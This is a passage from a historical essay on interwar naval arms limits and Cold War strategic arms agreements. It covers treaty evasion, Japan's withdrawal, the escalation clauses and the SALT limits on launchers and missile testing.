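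The treaty cut the building plans of all three navies. According to a British minister's statement in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, Britain dropped three heavy cruisers and Japan stopped at 12. The United States had planned 23 and would complete no more than 15 before 1936, with an option on three more.

Some provisions explicitly limited the rate of building. The United States could not begin its 16th heavy cruiser before 1933, its 17th before 1934 or its 18th before 1935. Japan could lay down up to 5,200 tons of destroyers in each of 1935 and 1936 to replace ships that would not reach retirement age until 1938 or 1939. This gave its yards steadier work than a strict replacement schedule would have.

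Navies now put their effort into whatever the limits did not cover. France and Italy had not accepted the limits on smaller ships, and in November 1931 they were building 60 of the 75 submarines under construction for the five powers. The treaty also exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan used this exemption to build torpedo boats armed almost as heavily as destroyers, which made them top-heavy. One of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in March 1934.

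### Better ships for the same tonnage

A navy could also improve the battleships it kept. Maurer writes that the United States and Japan rebuilt theirs extensively, and that by the early 1930s many American officers thought their fleet was better than Britain's. Japan gave its old battlecruisers new engines, which eventually brought them to about 30 knots.

The treaty's wording on rebuilding caused disputes. As naval gunnery improved, older ships needed to raise their guns higher to fire farther. According to Naval Gazing, the United States first read the treaty as forbidding this change, then decided it did not. Maurer reports complaints from British officials that American rebuilding broke the rules.

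Navies with equal numbers of ships could also differ in firepower. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* calculates that after the scrapping of 1930 the United States and Britain had the same number of capital ships, but the American ships had over 35 percent more heavy guns. The American advantage in weight of shells was only 10 percent.

The Washington Treaty limited aircraft carriers separately, to 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan. A new carrier could weigh up to 27,000 tons, and one converted from an unfinished capital ship up to 33,000, so hulls that the navies would otherwise have scrapped became some of the largest carriers in the world. The treaty did not count carriers of 10,000 tons or less, so in 1929 Japan began the Ryujo, designed at about 8,000 tons. The London treaty then counted carriers of any size.

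John Kuehn, a historian and former naval aviator, argues in *Agents of Innovation* (2009) that such limits helped the US Navy innovate. He attributes several advances, including the submarines that served in the Second World War, partly to the treaty's constraints. Pearlman (2010), reviewing the book, finds it convincing that the treaty left the US Navy stronger by 1941. But the military historian Geoffrey Till, whom Costlow quotes, found that the treaty made it harder for the British Admiralty to ask for carriers and aircraft, because politicians were hoping for further cuts.

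Some ships were heavier than the treaty allowed. The treaty measured *standard displacement*, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. American delegates had objected to counting fuel because their ships needed more of it to cross the Pacific. Navies could understate a ship's displacement by interpreting the definition loosely or by lying.

- The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga appeared in the navy's books at 33,000 tons but weighed about 36,000. The United States justified the extra 9 percent by applying the treaty's 3,000-ton allowance for modernizing old ships.
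- Italy's Zara-class cruisers weighed roughly 11,500 tons, about 15 percent over the limit. The British got good evidence of this in 1936, when one of them, the Gorizia, needed repairs in the dry dock at Gibraltar almost five years after entering service.
- Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons. They weighed around 11,000 after the navy strengthened their hulls, or nearly 30 percent more. Naval Gazing considers them probably the worst violators.

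Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of about 30 percent by reporting a false draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline), and that anything larger would become increasingly obvious. Such cheating seriously weakens a limit on each ship's quality, but it matters less for a limit on numbers, because a false draught can't hide an extra battleship. Navies that complied honestly could also end up with weaker ships than the treaty allowed. The first American treaty cruisers came out at about 9,100 tons, which was 900 tons below the limit, and that weight could have gone into thicker armour.

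### Ships and shipyards held in reserve

Japan had little room left in its carrier allowance. The converted Akagi and Kaga took up two thirds of it, even at their declared weight of 26,900 tons each. Between 1933 and 1936 Japan therefore began building five support ships for submarines and seaplanes, designed for later conversion into carriers.

The London treaty exempted support ships that had no heavy guns, torpedoes or armour, could not exceed 20 knots, and were not fitted to land aircraft. These conditions covered only a ship's equipment at the time, so a ship could qualify even if its hull and internal layout would suit a flight deck.

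Two of the five ships were carriers by early 1942, and the other three followed between late 1942 and the beginning of 1944. The conversions took longer than Japan had hoped. The navy expected to spend about three months on the submarine tender Taigei but needed nearly a year, partly because it had to replace her engines. Designing the ships for conversion gave Japan extra carriers, but not the sudden increase in strength its planners wanted.

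Japan could also move other ships between categories. It designed the Mogami-class cruisers to take 8-inch guns, but they entered service as light cruisers, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. Japan rearmed them with 8-inch guns from 1939. In 1930 it kept the battlecruiser Hiei as a training ship after agreeing to remove one of her four turrets, much of her armour and many of her boilers. By early 1940 it had rebuilt her as a fast battleship.

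The holiday in battleship building weakened Britain's shipbuilding industry, which was its reserve strength. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, had predicted this in 1921. He wanted battleship building to continue at a reduced pace, because idle yards would lose the ability to build large warships, leaving Britain unable to rearm when the holiday ended. Prime Minister David Lloyd George accepted that risk to cut spending.

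After Britain completed the Nelson and Rodney in 1927, its yards had no battleship to build for almost ten years. William Beardmore's yard at Dalmuir, which had built battleships, closed around 1930, and Palmers at Jarrow closed a few years later. Armour makers and gun-mounting shops also cut back and lost skilled workers. When Britain rearmed, it ordered armour from Czechoslovakia, and shortages of gun mountings delayed its new battleships.

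The treaty was only one cause of Britain's loss of shipbuilding capacity. The country also had too many shipyards after the war, and orders for merchant ships collapsed in the Depression. Britain still had enough capacity to begin five battleships in 1937. But a navy that relies on outbuilding its rivals, as Britain's did before 1914, loses more from a halt in building than one that relies on the ships it already has. Replacing battleships one at a time would have kept the industry alive but saved less money.

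### American underbuilding

The United States had the largest industrial capacity of the naval powers but used little of it for naval building. Before 1930 no treaty limited the number of its cruisers, yet in February 1927 it had only two under construction, compared with six for Japan and 11 for the British Empire, according to Hansard (1927).

Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, shows how the pattern continued under the London treaty. In May 1930 Representative Fred Britten introduced a bill to bring the navy up to its treaty limits. It would have authorized these ships:

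| Class | Tons to begin before 1936 |
|---|---|
| Light cruisers | 73,500 |
| Aircraft carriers | 69,000 |
| Destroyers | 55,500 |
| Submarines | 42,100 |

The total was 240,100 tons and would cost more than $500 million. The carrier figure was just over half of the American carrier allowance, a share the navy had still not used eight years after the Washington conference. Congress did not act on the bill. President Herbert Hoover opposed a large programme because he saw the treaty as a step towards disarmament and did not want to restart the competition.

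Senator David Walsh tried to add a statement to the American ratification that the country intended to build everything the treaty allowed, so that other governments would know in advance that the construction was not the start of another race. The Senate rejected the idea. Andrade thinks small annual programmes would have caused less alarm than Congress did in the 1920s by refusing steady building and then approving large batches of ships at once. A limit on the total does little to make a rival's building predictable if legislators approve the ships in bursts.

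In 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt put $238 million of public-works money into 32 new ships. The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 then authorized the navy to build up to its treaty limits, although Congress still had to approve the money each year.

Most of this restraint came from budgets and domestic politics. Andrade points out that the London treaty gave the United States room to expand its fleet of smaller warships considerably while holding back Britain and Japan. But the treaties also made it easier for Congress to refuse funding. The political scientist Robert Kaufman, on whom Costlow draws, found that Congress hesitated to pay for ships that another conference might soon ask it to scrap. Some of the underbuilding was therefore a side effect of arms control.

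### Whether the limits saved anything

The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz, whose *Calculated Risks* (1987) Maurer criticizes, compares arms limits to price controls, which hold down a price without removing the causes of inflation. He argues that the Washington Treaty pushed competition into other weapons, and that governments would not have paid for the banned battleships anyway. The second claim weakens the first. If governments would not have paid for the battleships, banning them freed little money for cruisers, though it could still have made cruisers more valuable.

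Maurer replies by pointing to what governments were planning in 1921. President Warren Harding told a journalist that if the other powers refused to agree, the United States would race them. The British government expected to build at least eight new capital ships, and perhaps twelve. After another year of work, seven more American ships would have been more than half built and harder to give up. Maurer concludes that the cruiser competition was much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race would have been.

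The tonnages suggest that substitution used up only part of the savings on battleships. The 1930 treaty allowed the three largest navies a combined 435,200 tons of heavy cruisers, about a third of the 1.3 million tons of capital ships they had cancelled or dropped after the Washington conference. The price per ton was similar, since a British heavy cruiser cost about £2 million and the battleship Nelson about £7.5 million. Rebuilt battleships and extra submarines would add to the cost of substitution, but the navies would have bought some cruisers anyway. The largest uncertainty is how many of the cancelled battleships they would have finished. If they would have finished very few, substitution may have used up all of the savings.

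It is harder to tell whether the result was safer. StrategyPage's *Book Review* reports that the naval historian John Jordan does not think the treaty was disastrous for any of its parties, since it set a stable ratio among the fleets. Goldman (1994), in *Sunken Treaties*, distinguishes arms control that only limits weapons from arms control that also settles political disputes. On her approach, counting cruisers cannot show whether the Washington system worked, because the naval limits were part of a wider settlement in the Pacific.

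Kaufman is more critical, noting that American building did not keep pace with Japan's between 1921 and 1938. He adds that American restraint did not lead Japan to restrain itself and may have tempted its navy into an unrestricted race. His criticism applies more to the ships the United States didn't build than to the treaty limits themselves, because a ratio protects the side with the larger allowance only if that side builds enough of what it is allowed.

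## How the naval limits ended in the 1930s

### The exit rules and the first escalator clause

Under Article XXIII of the Washington Treaty, the treaty would run until the end of 1936 or until two years after any party gave notice, whichever came later. One party's notice would end it for all five. The London treaty of 1930 expired automatically on 31 December 1936, and the parties were to meet in 1935 to write a replacement.

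Almost all the limits could therefore end on the same day. If no government had given notice, the Washington tonnage totals and the freeze on Pacific bases would have continued into 1937, but the cruiser totals and the battleship holiday would still have lapsed.

The London treaty also had an *escalator clause*, which lets parties exceed a limit if an outsider or a violator does. In the text printed by NavWeaps, the clause applied to Britain, the United States and Japan, the only parties with totals for smaller warships. If one of them thought that building by any other country threatened its security, it could increase its own tonnage after telling the other two, which could then make proportionate increases in the same categories. None of these increases required anyone's consent. American officials disagreed about whether a British increase in light cruisers would entitle the United States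 to more heavy ones, and never settled the question.

In July 1936 Britain used the clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit. The United States did the same "very reluctantly", according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). Japan's proportionate share was about 28,000 tons. Papers Past's *Old Naval Vessels* reports that Japan decided to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines, although Britain had claimed no extra submarines. In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*, Bingham quotes a British official who was not very alarmed by the old submarines but could not see how Japan had reached its figures.

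The three navies added no new ships this way and only kept old ones that they were due to scrap by 31 December 1936, the treaty's last day. But the episode shows how an escalator clause can spread an increase from one country to others. Britain could use the clause only in response to countries outside the three-power limits, but the United States and Japan then kept more ships because Britain had.

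### Japan's navy turns against the limits

The 1930 treaty gave Japan 60 percent of the American total in heavy cruisers, but the Japanese navy wanted 70. As a compromise, the American negotiators offered to build more slowly. They delayed their last three heavy cruisers, which left Japan with 72 percent of the American tonnage until 1936. According to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian, an American diplomat told the Japanese foreign minister during the talks that the United States had agreed not to fortify its Pacific possessions because Japan accepted the 10:6 ratio. He added that the United States would resume its full building programme if the talks failed.

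Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the terms over the objections of the Naval General Staff. Its chief, Kato Kanji (no relation to the Kato who had agreed to the Washington limits), resigned. Opponents accused the cabinet of usurping the emperor's right to command the armed forces. The government won ratification in October 1930, but in November a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died the next year.

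In September 1931 Japanese army units began seizing Manchuria without orders from Tokyo. The seizure broke the Nine-Power Treaty, in which the powers at Washington had promised to respect China's territory. Young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932. Over the next two years the navy minister, Osumi Mineo, retired many of the senior officers who had supported the limits.

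Britain, the United States and Japan began preliminary talks in London in October 1934. Japan asked the other powers to join it in giving notice to end the Washington Treaty. None agreed, so it gave notice alone on 29 December, two days before the earliest deadline. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito said that Japan wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system" and had no intention of enlarging its navy. Naval authorities in Tokyo had joyfully radioed the government's decision to give notice to their commanders, according to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934).

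Hull (1934), the American secretary of state, accepted in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that Japan was within its rights. He pointed out that the limits would remain in force for two more years, which left time to negotiate.

### The "common upper limit"

At the London conference, which opened in December 1935, Japan proposed a single ceiling for all navies, low enough that the larger ones would have to shrink. Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, later described this as changing the ratio from 5-5-3 to 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. Japan had nine battleships, while Britain and the United States had 15 each. A common limit of nine would have made Britain and the United States scrap six each, and a limit of 15 would have let Japan build six more.

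The Americans replied that equal fleets would not make countries equally secure. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, Davis argued that some countries are easier to defend than others because of their coastlines, distance from rivals and the possessions they have to protect. An equal navy would give a country that was easier to defend far more strength than it needed for defence. Japan accepted that needs differed and offered small adjustments within the common limit. Davis answered that this was still a ratio system, with the ratio set at parity.

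His argument was reasonable, but compromise was difficult because a ratio that made Japan safe from an American attack would have made it hard for the American fleet to cross the Pacific and defend the Philippines. Japan left the conference on 15 January 1936.

### The treaty of 1936

Britain, France and the United States signed the Second London Naval Treaty in March 1936. It set no ratios between fleets and no limits on total tonnage. Davis (1936) told American senators in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to renew those ratios and limits.

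The UK Foreign Office text instead limits the size of each ship, to 35,000 tons for battleships, 23,000 for aircraft carriers and 2,000 for submarines. Until the end of 1942, the treaty also banned new heavy cruisers, light cruisers above 8,000 tons, and capital ships between 10,000 and 17,500 tons. The capital ship ban was meant to stop countries from evading the cruiser ban by building slightly larger ships.

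In the first four months of each year, every party had to send the others its building programme for that year. It also had to send the displacement, dimensions, speed and guns of each planned ship. It could not lay a ship's keel until four months after the others had received both the programme and the ship's details, and an important change to the design restarted the four-month wait.

These rules ended surprise and slowed reactions. A government that had already submitted its programme usually had to wait until the next year's programme to add ships in response to another party's building, as long as that party stayed within the limits. The four-month delay was short, but battleships took at least three years to build, so the parties would know about each other's new ships long before those ships could fight.

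Davis blamed the Washington Treaty's rigidity for Japan's decision to end it, and hoped the new treaty would last longer because it was more flexible. But he was asking the Senate to approve his own agreement, and Japan rejected the more flexible treaty too.

### Raising the limits without proof

The treaty's rule on battleship guns put the navy that designed its ships first at a disadvantage. The rule limited guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any of the Washington powers had not accepted it by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose. Britain had already designed its first five new battleships around 14-inch guns and kept them to avoid delay, while the United States, which started later, switched to 16-inch guns.

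The limit on displacement was harder to raise. Under Article 25, a party could exceed it only if a country outside the treaty had ordered, built or acquired an oversized ship. Early in February 1938, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan to assure them that it was not doing so. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that Japan had refused within a week and had also declined to discuss future limits (Hansard, 1938).

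The treaty powers disagreed about what they could conclude from the refusal. Moffat wrote in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* that the US Navy wanted to use Article 25 anyway. Davis thought nobody could certify that Japan had ordered such ships. He preferred Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstance but let a party alter its programme only for the current year. Johnson reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that the French could not confirm the Japanese construction either.

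The United States chose Article 25. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He based the decision on Japan's refusal to supply information, a ground that Article 25 did not mention.

The Japanese ambassador in London had meanwhile asked privately what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The Foreign Office wanted Japan to state that it had not built, was not building and did not intend to build anything outside the limits, and to give maximum tonnages and gun sizes. Japan could not honestly have said this, because it had begun a battleship of about 64,000 tons the previous November.

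On 30 June 1938, after three months of consultation, the treaty powers raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that this was higher than Britain wanted but the lowest figure the parties could agree on (Hansard). Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. Germany signed a similar protocol that day, so its limit also rose because of a suspected Japanese ship.

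### What other navies knew about Yamato

Japan planned to compensate for having fewer ships by building better ones. In 1936 its navy minister told a secret session of parliament that the freedom to choose its own designs would give Japan an advantage that made equal numbers unnecessary, according to an American attaché's report quoted by NavWeaps. The navy was discussing guns for the Yamato class in 1934 and 1935, while the Washington Treaty was still in force, but designing them broke no rule. Japan laid down the Yamato in November 1937 and her sister ship Musashi in March 1938, after it had legally left the naval treaties. The ships exceeded the old treaty limits, but neither building them nor keeping them secret was a violation.

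The navy hid part of the cost by budgeting for destroyers it never meant to build. It labelled the 18.1-inch guns as 40 cm, or 15.7 inches. At Nagasaki it hung large curtains around the Musashi and built a warehouse that blocked the view from the American consulate. In January 1939 a British attaché estimated from welding lights behind the curtains that the hull was more than 720 feet long, when it was actually well over 800.

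The table combines the NavWeaps chronology with a telegram by Grew (1936), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1936 | Naval attachés in Tokyo | Possibly 50,000 | 16-inch or larger |
| January 1938 | British, German and French attachés | 45,000 | Probably 16-inch |
| October 1942 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 35,000 | Nine 16-inch |
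| February 1944 | US analysts, from an aerial photograph | At least 60,000 | 18-inch |
| Actual | | About 64,000 | Nine 18.1-inch |

The 1942 estimate was worse than the attachés' guess six years earlier. Grew had even heard from his British colleague that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. But the Americans counted ships much more accurately. In January 1938 their attaché reported that Japan was building two battleships and planning a third and possibly a fourth, and Japan eventually began four. A treaty that limited only the number of battleships would have been easier to check than the 1936 treaty, which limited only their size and guns.

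### The Anglo-German ceiling

Germany agreed in June 1935 to keep its fleet at or below 35 percent of the British Commonwealth's tonnage. NavWeaps' *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) makes this ratio permanent, whatever other countries built. Germany could have up to 45 percent of British submarine tonnage, and could claim equality after friendly discussions. Once the general treaties expired, the 35 percent applied to the tonnage Britain actually had, so for every 100,000 tons Britain added, Germany could add 35,000.

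For battleships, this ceiling was far above what German yards could soon build. By April 1939 Germany had completed two battleships and three smaller armoured ships that counted as capital ships. Their declared tonnage was less than a fifth of British capital-ship tonnage. Britain gave Germany forecasts of British naval strength as far ahead as 1943 so that Germany could plan to use its full quota. These forecasts appear in the British reply of June 1939, published by WW2DB as *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* (1939).

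The same document shows that the limit did restrict heavy cruisers, allowing Germany only five. Germany also neared the submarine limit, and claimed equality in December 1938. The agreement influenced which ships Germany built more than how fast it built them.

Adolf Hitler probably never meant to keep to the ceiling once he could exceed it. By the end of June 1935 he had assured his naval commander that Germany would eventually bring its fleet to full strength and use it against Britain, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Joachim von Ribbentrop after the Conclusion of the German-British Naval Treaty*. In January 1939 he approved a plan for a fleet far above the 35 percent ceiling, and three months later he renounced the agreement. In WW2DB's *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement* (1939), Germany blamed a British policy of "encirclement".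 It also stopped exchanging information but promised to observe the limits on types of ship.

Britain objected that the agreement was permanent and had no provision for one side to end it, but this made no practical difference. Germany left without notice, unlike Japan, which had given two years' notice under a treaty that allowed it to leave.

### Building before and after 1936

The three largest navies started building capital ships at a much higher rate after 1936. The last column of the table shows how many they would have started from 1931 to 1936 if the London treaty had not postponed construction.

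| | Begun Feb 1922–Dec 1936 | Begun Jan 1937–Aug 1939 | Washington schedule, 1931–36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| United States | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Japan | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 2 | 13 | 26 |
| Average per year | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

Most of the jump from 0.13 to 4.9 ships a year would have happened even under the Washington schedule, which would have produced 4.3 a year. Most of the existing battleships were more than 20 years old, and the postponements had left every navy with a backlog. In January 1936 Britain approved a schedule for ten new battleships by 1940–41, at two, three, two, two and one a year, according to the Navy General Board.

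The ships were also larger. The 13 ships' planned tonnage came to about 196,000 tons a year, compared with 152,000 under the Washington schedule. Yamato and Musashi account for much of the difference. Britain might have started more ships if its yards had not shrunk during the holiday.

### Why the limits ended

Japan said it left the treaty system because it resented its inferior ratio. Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers* reports that in February 1938 an official of the Japanese Admiralty was still refusing to step back towards "the yoke of the ratio system". The resentment was genuine, but it had existed since 1922, so it cannot explain why Japan left when it did. Japan also refused to join the 1936 treaty, which had no ratio. This is only partial evidence against Japan's explanation, because limiting the size of ships but not their number favours the country that can afford more of them. Japan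 was also not very interested in equality by then. In December 1936 its navy minister said that the new building programme did not aim at parity in numbers.

The rise of the anti-treaty officers explains the timing better. The Japanese navy had opposed the terms in 1921 and 1930, but governments overruled it both times. By 1934 many of the admirals who might have defended the limits had retired, and politicians who defied the armed forces risked assassination. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, Grew (1934) warned that the army and navy could override the government. A Dutch colleague had told him that the navy wanted to match the army's exploits in Manchuria to keep its standing with the public.

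The officers' success also depended on a change in Japan's political aims. Japan had put good relations with the United States first in 1921, but after 1931 it no longer did, and it was expanding in China against American opposition. It had broken the Washington settlement's terms on China three years before it gave notice that it would end the naval treaty.

American rebuilding made the ratio worse for Japan. The United States had earlier built less than the treaties allowed, which kept Japan's actual strength well above 60 percent of America's in several classes of ship, but the American programmes of 1933 and 1934 threatened to end that advantage. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, thought Japan had based its naval policy on the belief that the Americans would never build up to their limits. But American rebuilding was a poor reason for Japan to leave, because without a treaty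 the Americans could build even more. Grew expected Japan to see this and seek a compromise, but it did not.

Countries outside the limits did more damage in Europe than in the Pacific. Between 1932 and the end of 1936, France, Italy and Germany began ten capital ships while the three largest navies began none. Germany was not a party to the Washington Treaty, and France and Italy still had unused allowances. Hall treats both Germany and Japan as threats to naval limitation. German building cannot explain Japan's notice of withdrawal, which came before most of these ships were begun. But it helps explain why France and Italy would not renew the limits on numbers, and the five-power system would have been in trouble even if Japan had stayed.

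The limits themselves caused some of these problems. The ratio gave Japanese officers a grievance to use against civilian governments, the postponements produced a backlog of old ships, and the shared expiry date forced governments to renegotiate almost everything at once. Better drafting could have spread out the building and the expiry dates, but it could not have made a limit acceptable to a Japanese government expanding in China, or to Hitler once he wanted a fleet to fight Britain.

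Leaving the treaty system did not give Japan lasting naval strength. Kato Tomosaburo had warned in 1921 that the Americans could outbuild Japan, and he was right. By 1941, after Congress had approved a huge naval expansion, Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of the American one to about 30 percent by 1944.

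## Limits on nuclear production, testing and enrichment capacity

### The launcher freeze of 1972

In the 1930s, American analysts could count Japan's new battleships but not judge their size. Similarly, forty years later, analysts could reliably count missile silos in satellite images but could not tell how many warheads a missile carried. The SALT I negotiators limited what could be counted by satellite, such as silos.

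The Interim Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 for five years, set a building holiday for land-based launchers. In the text posted by the Federation of American Scientists, each side agrees not to start building new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains that a party could add some submarine launchers above its starting number, but only if it dismantled as many older launchers. The United States could go from 656 submarine launchers to 710, an increase equal to its 54 ageing Titan II missiles.

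The freeze mostly constrained the Soviet Union, whose ICBM force had been growing by about 200 a year, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Another five years at that pace would have added 1,000 silos to the 1,618 it was allowed. The United States gave up almost nothing, since it had no plans for more land-based launchers. The American briefing notes *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) mention this as a selling point, but they also acknowledge that the Soviet Union might not have intended to build more either.

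In a paper from the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), a critic of the agreement objected that its supporters compared the permitted forces with what they presumed the Soviet Union would have built in five years, rather than with the forces that existed when the talks began. The supporters' comparison is the right one for a limit on growth, but it depends on a forecast that nobody can check once the limit is in place.

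The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries were developing missiles with *multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles* (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The United States had begun deploying them in 1970. The 1972 warhead figures in the table are the Pentagon's public estimates from that year, and *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) reprints the later ones.

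| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers allowed | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, starting number | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Strategic warheads, mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Strategic warheads, January 1979 | 9,200 | 5,000 |
| Strategic warheads, January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

The American total rose by about 60 percent in six and a half years, and the Soviet total doubled. Norris and Cochran think the Pentagon's figures are too low for both countries in every year, but their own estimates show the same growth.

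Under the naval treaties, effort had moved from battleships to other kinds of ship, but under this agreement much of it went into the missiles whose launchers had been frozen. According to the 1972 briefing notes, new missiles were expected to raise the number of warheads on the American Minuteman force from about 1,100 to 2,100 without any new silos.

### Why the negotiators left warheads free

The difficulty of verification was a poor excuse for not banning flight tests of MIRVs. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that the United States could have monitored such a ban without sending inspectors. A government advisory committee told the Nixon administration the same. In Krepon's view, the American and Soviet governments both wanted the weapons and arranged the talks to avoid a ban.

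Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later explained why the United States had wanted MIRVs. They were a cheap way to add warheads when Congress was hostile to military spending, and a hedge against Soviet missile defences. The companion treaty on missile defence removed much of the need for that hedge. But the Soviet Union was building 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, regarded MIRVs as the counterweight. The agreement's supporters could accept more Soviet launchers because they were counting on more American warheads.

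This advantage was temporary. Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more warheads than American ones. According to the US Department of Defense history, James Schlesinger, a later defence secretary, argued that a lead in MIRVs was worth little if the missiles lacked accuracy and payload. The Soviet Union then sharply increased the number of warheads on its ICBMs, and the United States responded in the late 1970s and early 1980s with a massive buildup of its own (Podvig, 2008, *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*).

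Kissinger said in 1974 he wished he had thought harder about a world of MIRVs. Krepon doesn't believe Kissinger had failed to foresee it. The Wilson Center's historical study *Diverting the Arms Race* calls the decision to proceed with MIRVs a mistake, and describes a contest between the White House and the government's arms control agency, which wanted both sides to stop where they were. A ban would have been easiest before the United States finished testing. The Soviet Union did not flight-test its own MIRVs until 1973, so a ban signed in 1972 would have left it without a weapon the United States already had.

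The launcher freeze itself held. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it was behind schedule in dismantling 41 old launchers to make room for new submarine missiles, and it finished the work within months. Critics also objected to the SS-19, which was much bigger than the missile it replaced, but the agreement did not define a "heavy" missile precisely enough to forbid it. Neither complaint concerned new silos. Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* warned that small breaches could add up and shift the military balance. When the agreement expired in October 1977, both governments said they would keep observing it while they negotiated SALT II.

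### One new missile each

SALT II, signed in June 1979, tried to limit development as well as deployment. Until the end of 1985, each side could flight-test and deploy only one new type of ICBM. An earlier American offer, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, was stricter and would have let each side test one new type but deploy none.

A limit on new missile types needs a definition of "new". SALT II counted a missile as new if it differed by more than 5 percent from an existing one in length, diameter, launch weight or payload, or if it had a different number of stages or type of fuel. It also froze the number of warheads on existing types and allowed ten on the new type. American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* also reports that a party modernizing a silo could enlarge it by at most 32 percent, and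 could not keep more missiles near its launchers than normal operations required. The restriction on nearby missiles was meant to prevent breakout, because spare missiles beside the silos would have allowed a second salvo.

Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reported that the definition was among the last points the negotiators settled, along with the use of codes in missile tests. The two disputes were connected because a 5 percent rule was very hard to check if the test signals were in code. A test missile radios its performance to its designers, and the other country could use those signals to estimate the missile's weight and payload.

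The United States used its allowance for the MX missile, and the Soviet Union used its own for the SS-24. The Soviet Union then tested the SS-25, which it described as an upgrade of a 1960s missile. The Reagan administration called it a forbidden second new type, saying its payload exceeded the older missile's by far more than 5 percent. The two sides disagreed about the measurements of both missiles.

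The US Senate never voted on SALT II, but both governments said they would not undercut it. In May 1986 President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the treaty, and in November the country exceeded one of its numerical limits. The treaty would have expired by then if it had been ratified.

### Quotas on flight tests

In March 1977 the Carter administration had proposed slowing development more directly. President Carter described a limit of six test firings a year for intercontinental missiles and also for medium-range ones (American Presidency Project). According to a Soviet record published by the Wilson Center (1977), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance presented the quota together with a freeze on new types of ICBM.

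A quota on flight tests limits how quickly engineers can learn whether a missile works. Suppose a new missile needs 20 flights before a military will rely on it. Under a quota of six a year, that takes more than three years, and every flight used to check an older missile lengthens the wait. Fewer flights also leave more uncertainty about the missile's reliability. If a missile succeeds in all of six tests, its owner can be 95 percent confident only that it works at least 61 percent of the time. After 20 successes in a row, that figure rises to 86 percent.

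Supporters of a quota on missile flight tests thought nuclear war would be less likely if governments were less sure their missiles would work. A government planning to destroy all of its enemy's silos in a first strike needs nearly every missile to work, while a government that only wants to deter an attack can tolerate many failures. The quota would also be easy to check, since radars and satellites detect long-range missile flights.

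A quota on missile flight tests may not slow modernization much, because engineers can test engines and guidance systems on the ground and gather more data from each flight. A quota also favours the side that has finished testing its current missiles. It could make old missiles less reliable, which might worry a government enough to build more of them. No two countries have tried such a quota for long enough to show which effect is larger.

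The Soviet Union rejected the whole American package. Soviet leaders thought it contradicted a deal they had made with President Ford in 1974, according to the summary in the Wilson Center's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977). The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the next meeting between Vance and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, quotes Gromyko still complaining in May of the package's "one-sided nature".

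His argument was reasonable, because the proposal would have frozen ICBMs with multiple warheads at about 550, the number the United States had already deployed and did not plan to exceed. Soviet deployment was still under way, and SALT II eventually allowed 820. Vance also wanted the Soviet Union to cut its heaviest missiles from 300 to 150, and the United States had nothing comparable. In return, the United States would have given up the MX, which existed only on paper. The proposal's failure therefore provides little evidence about flight-test quotas, which were a small part of the package.

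### Nuclear test bans

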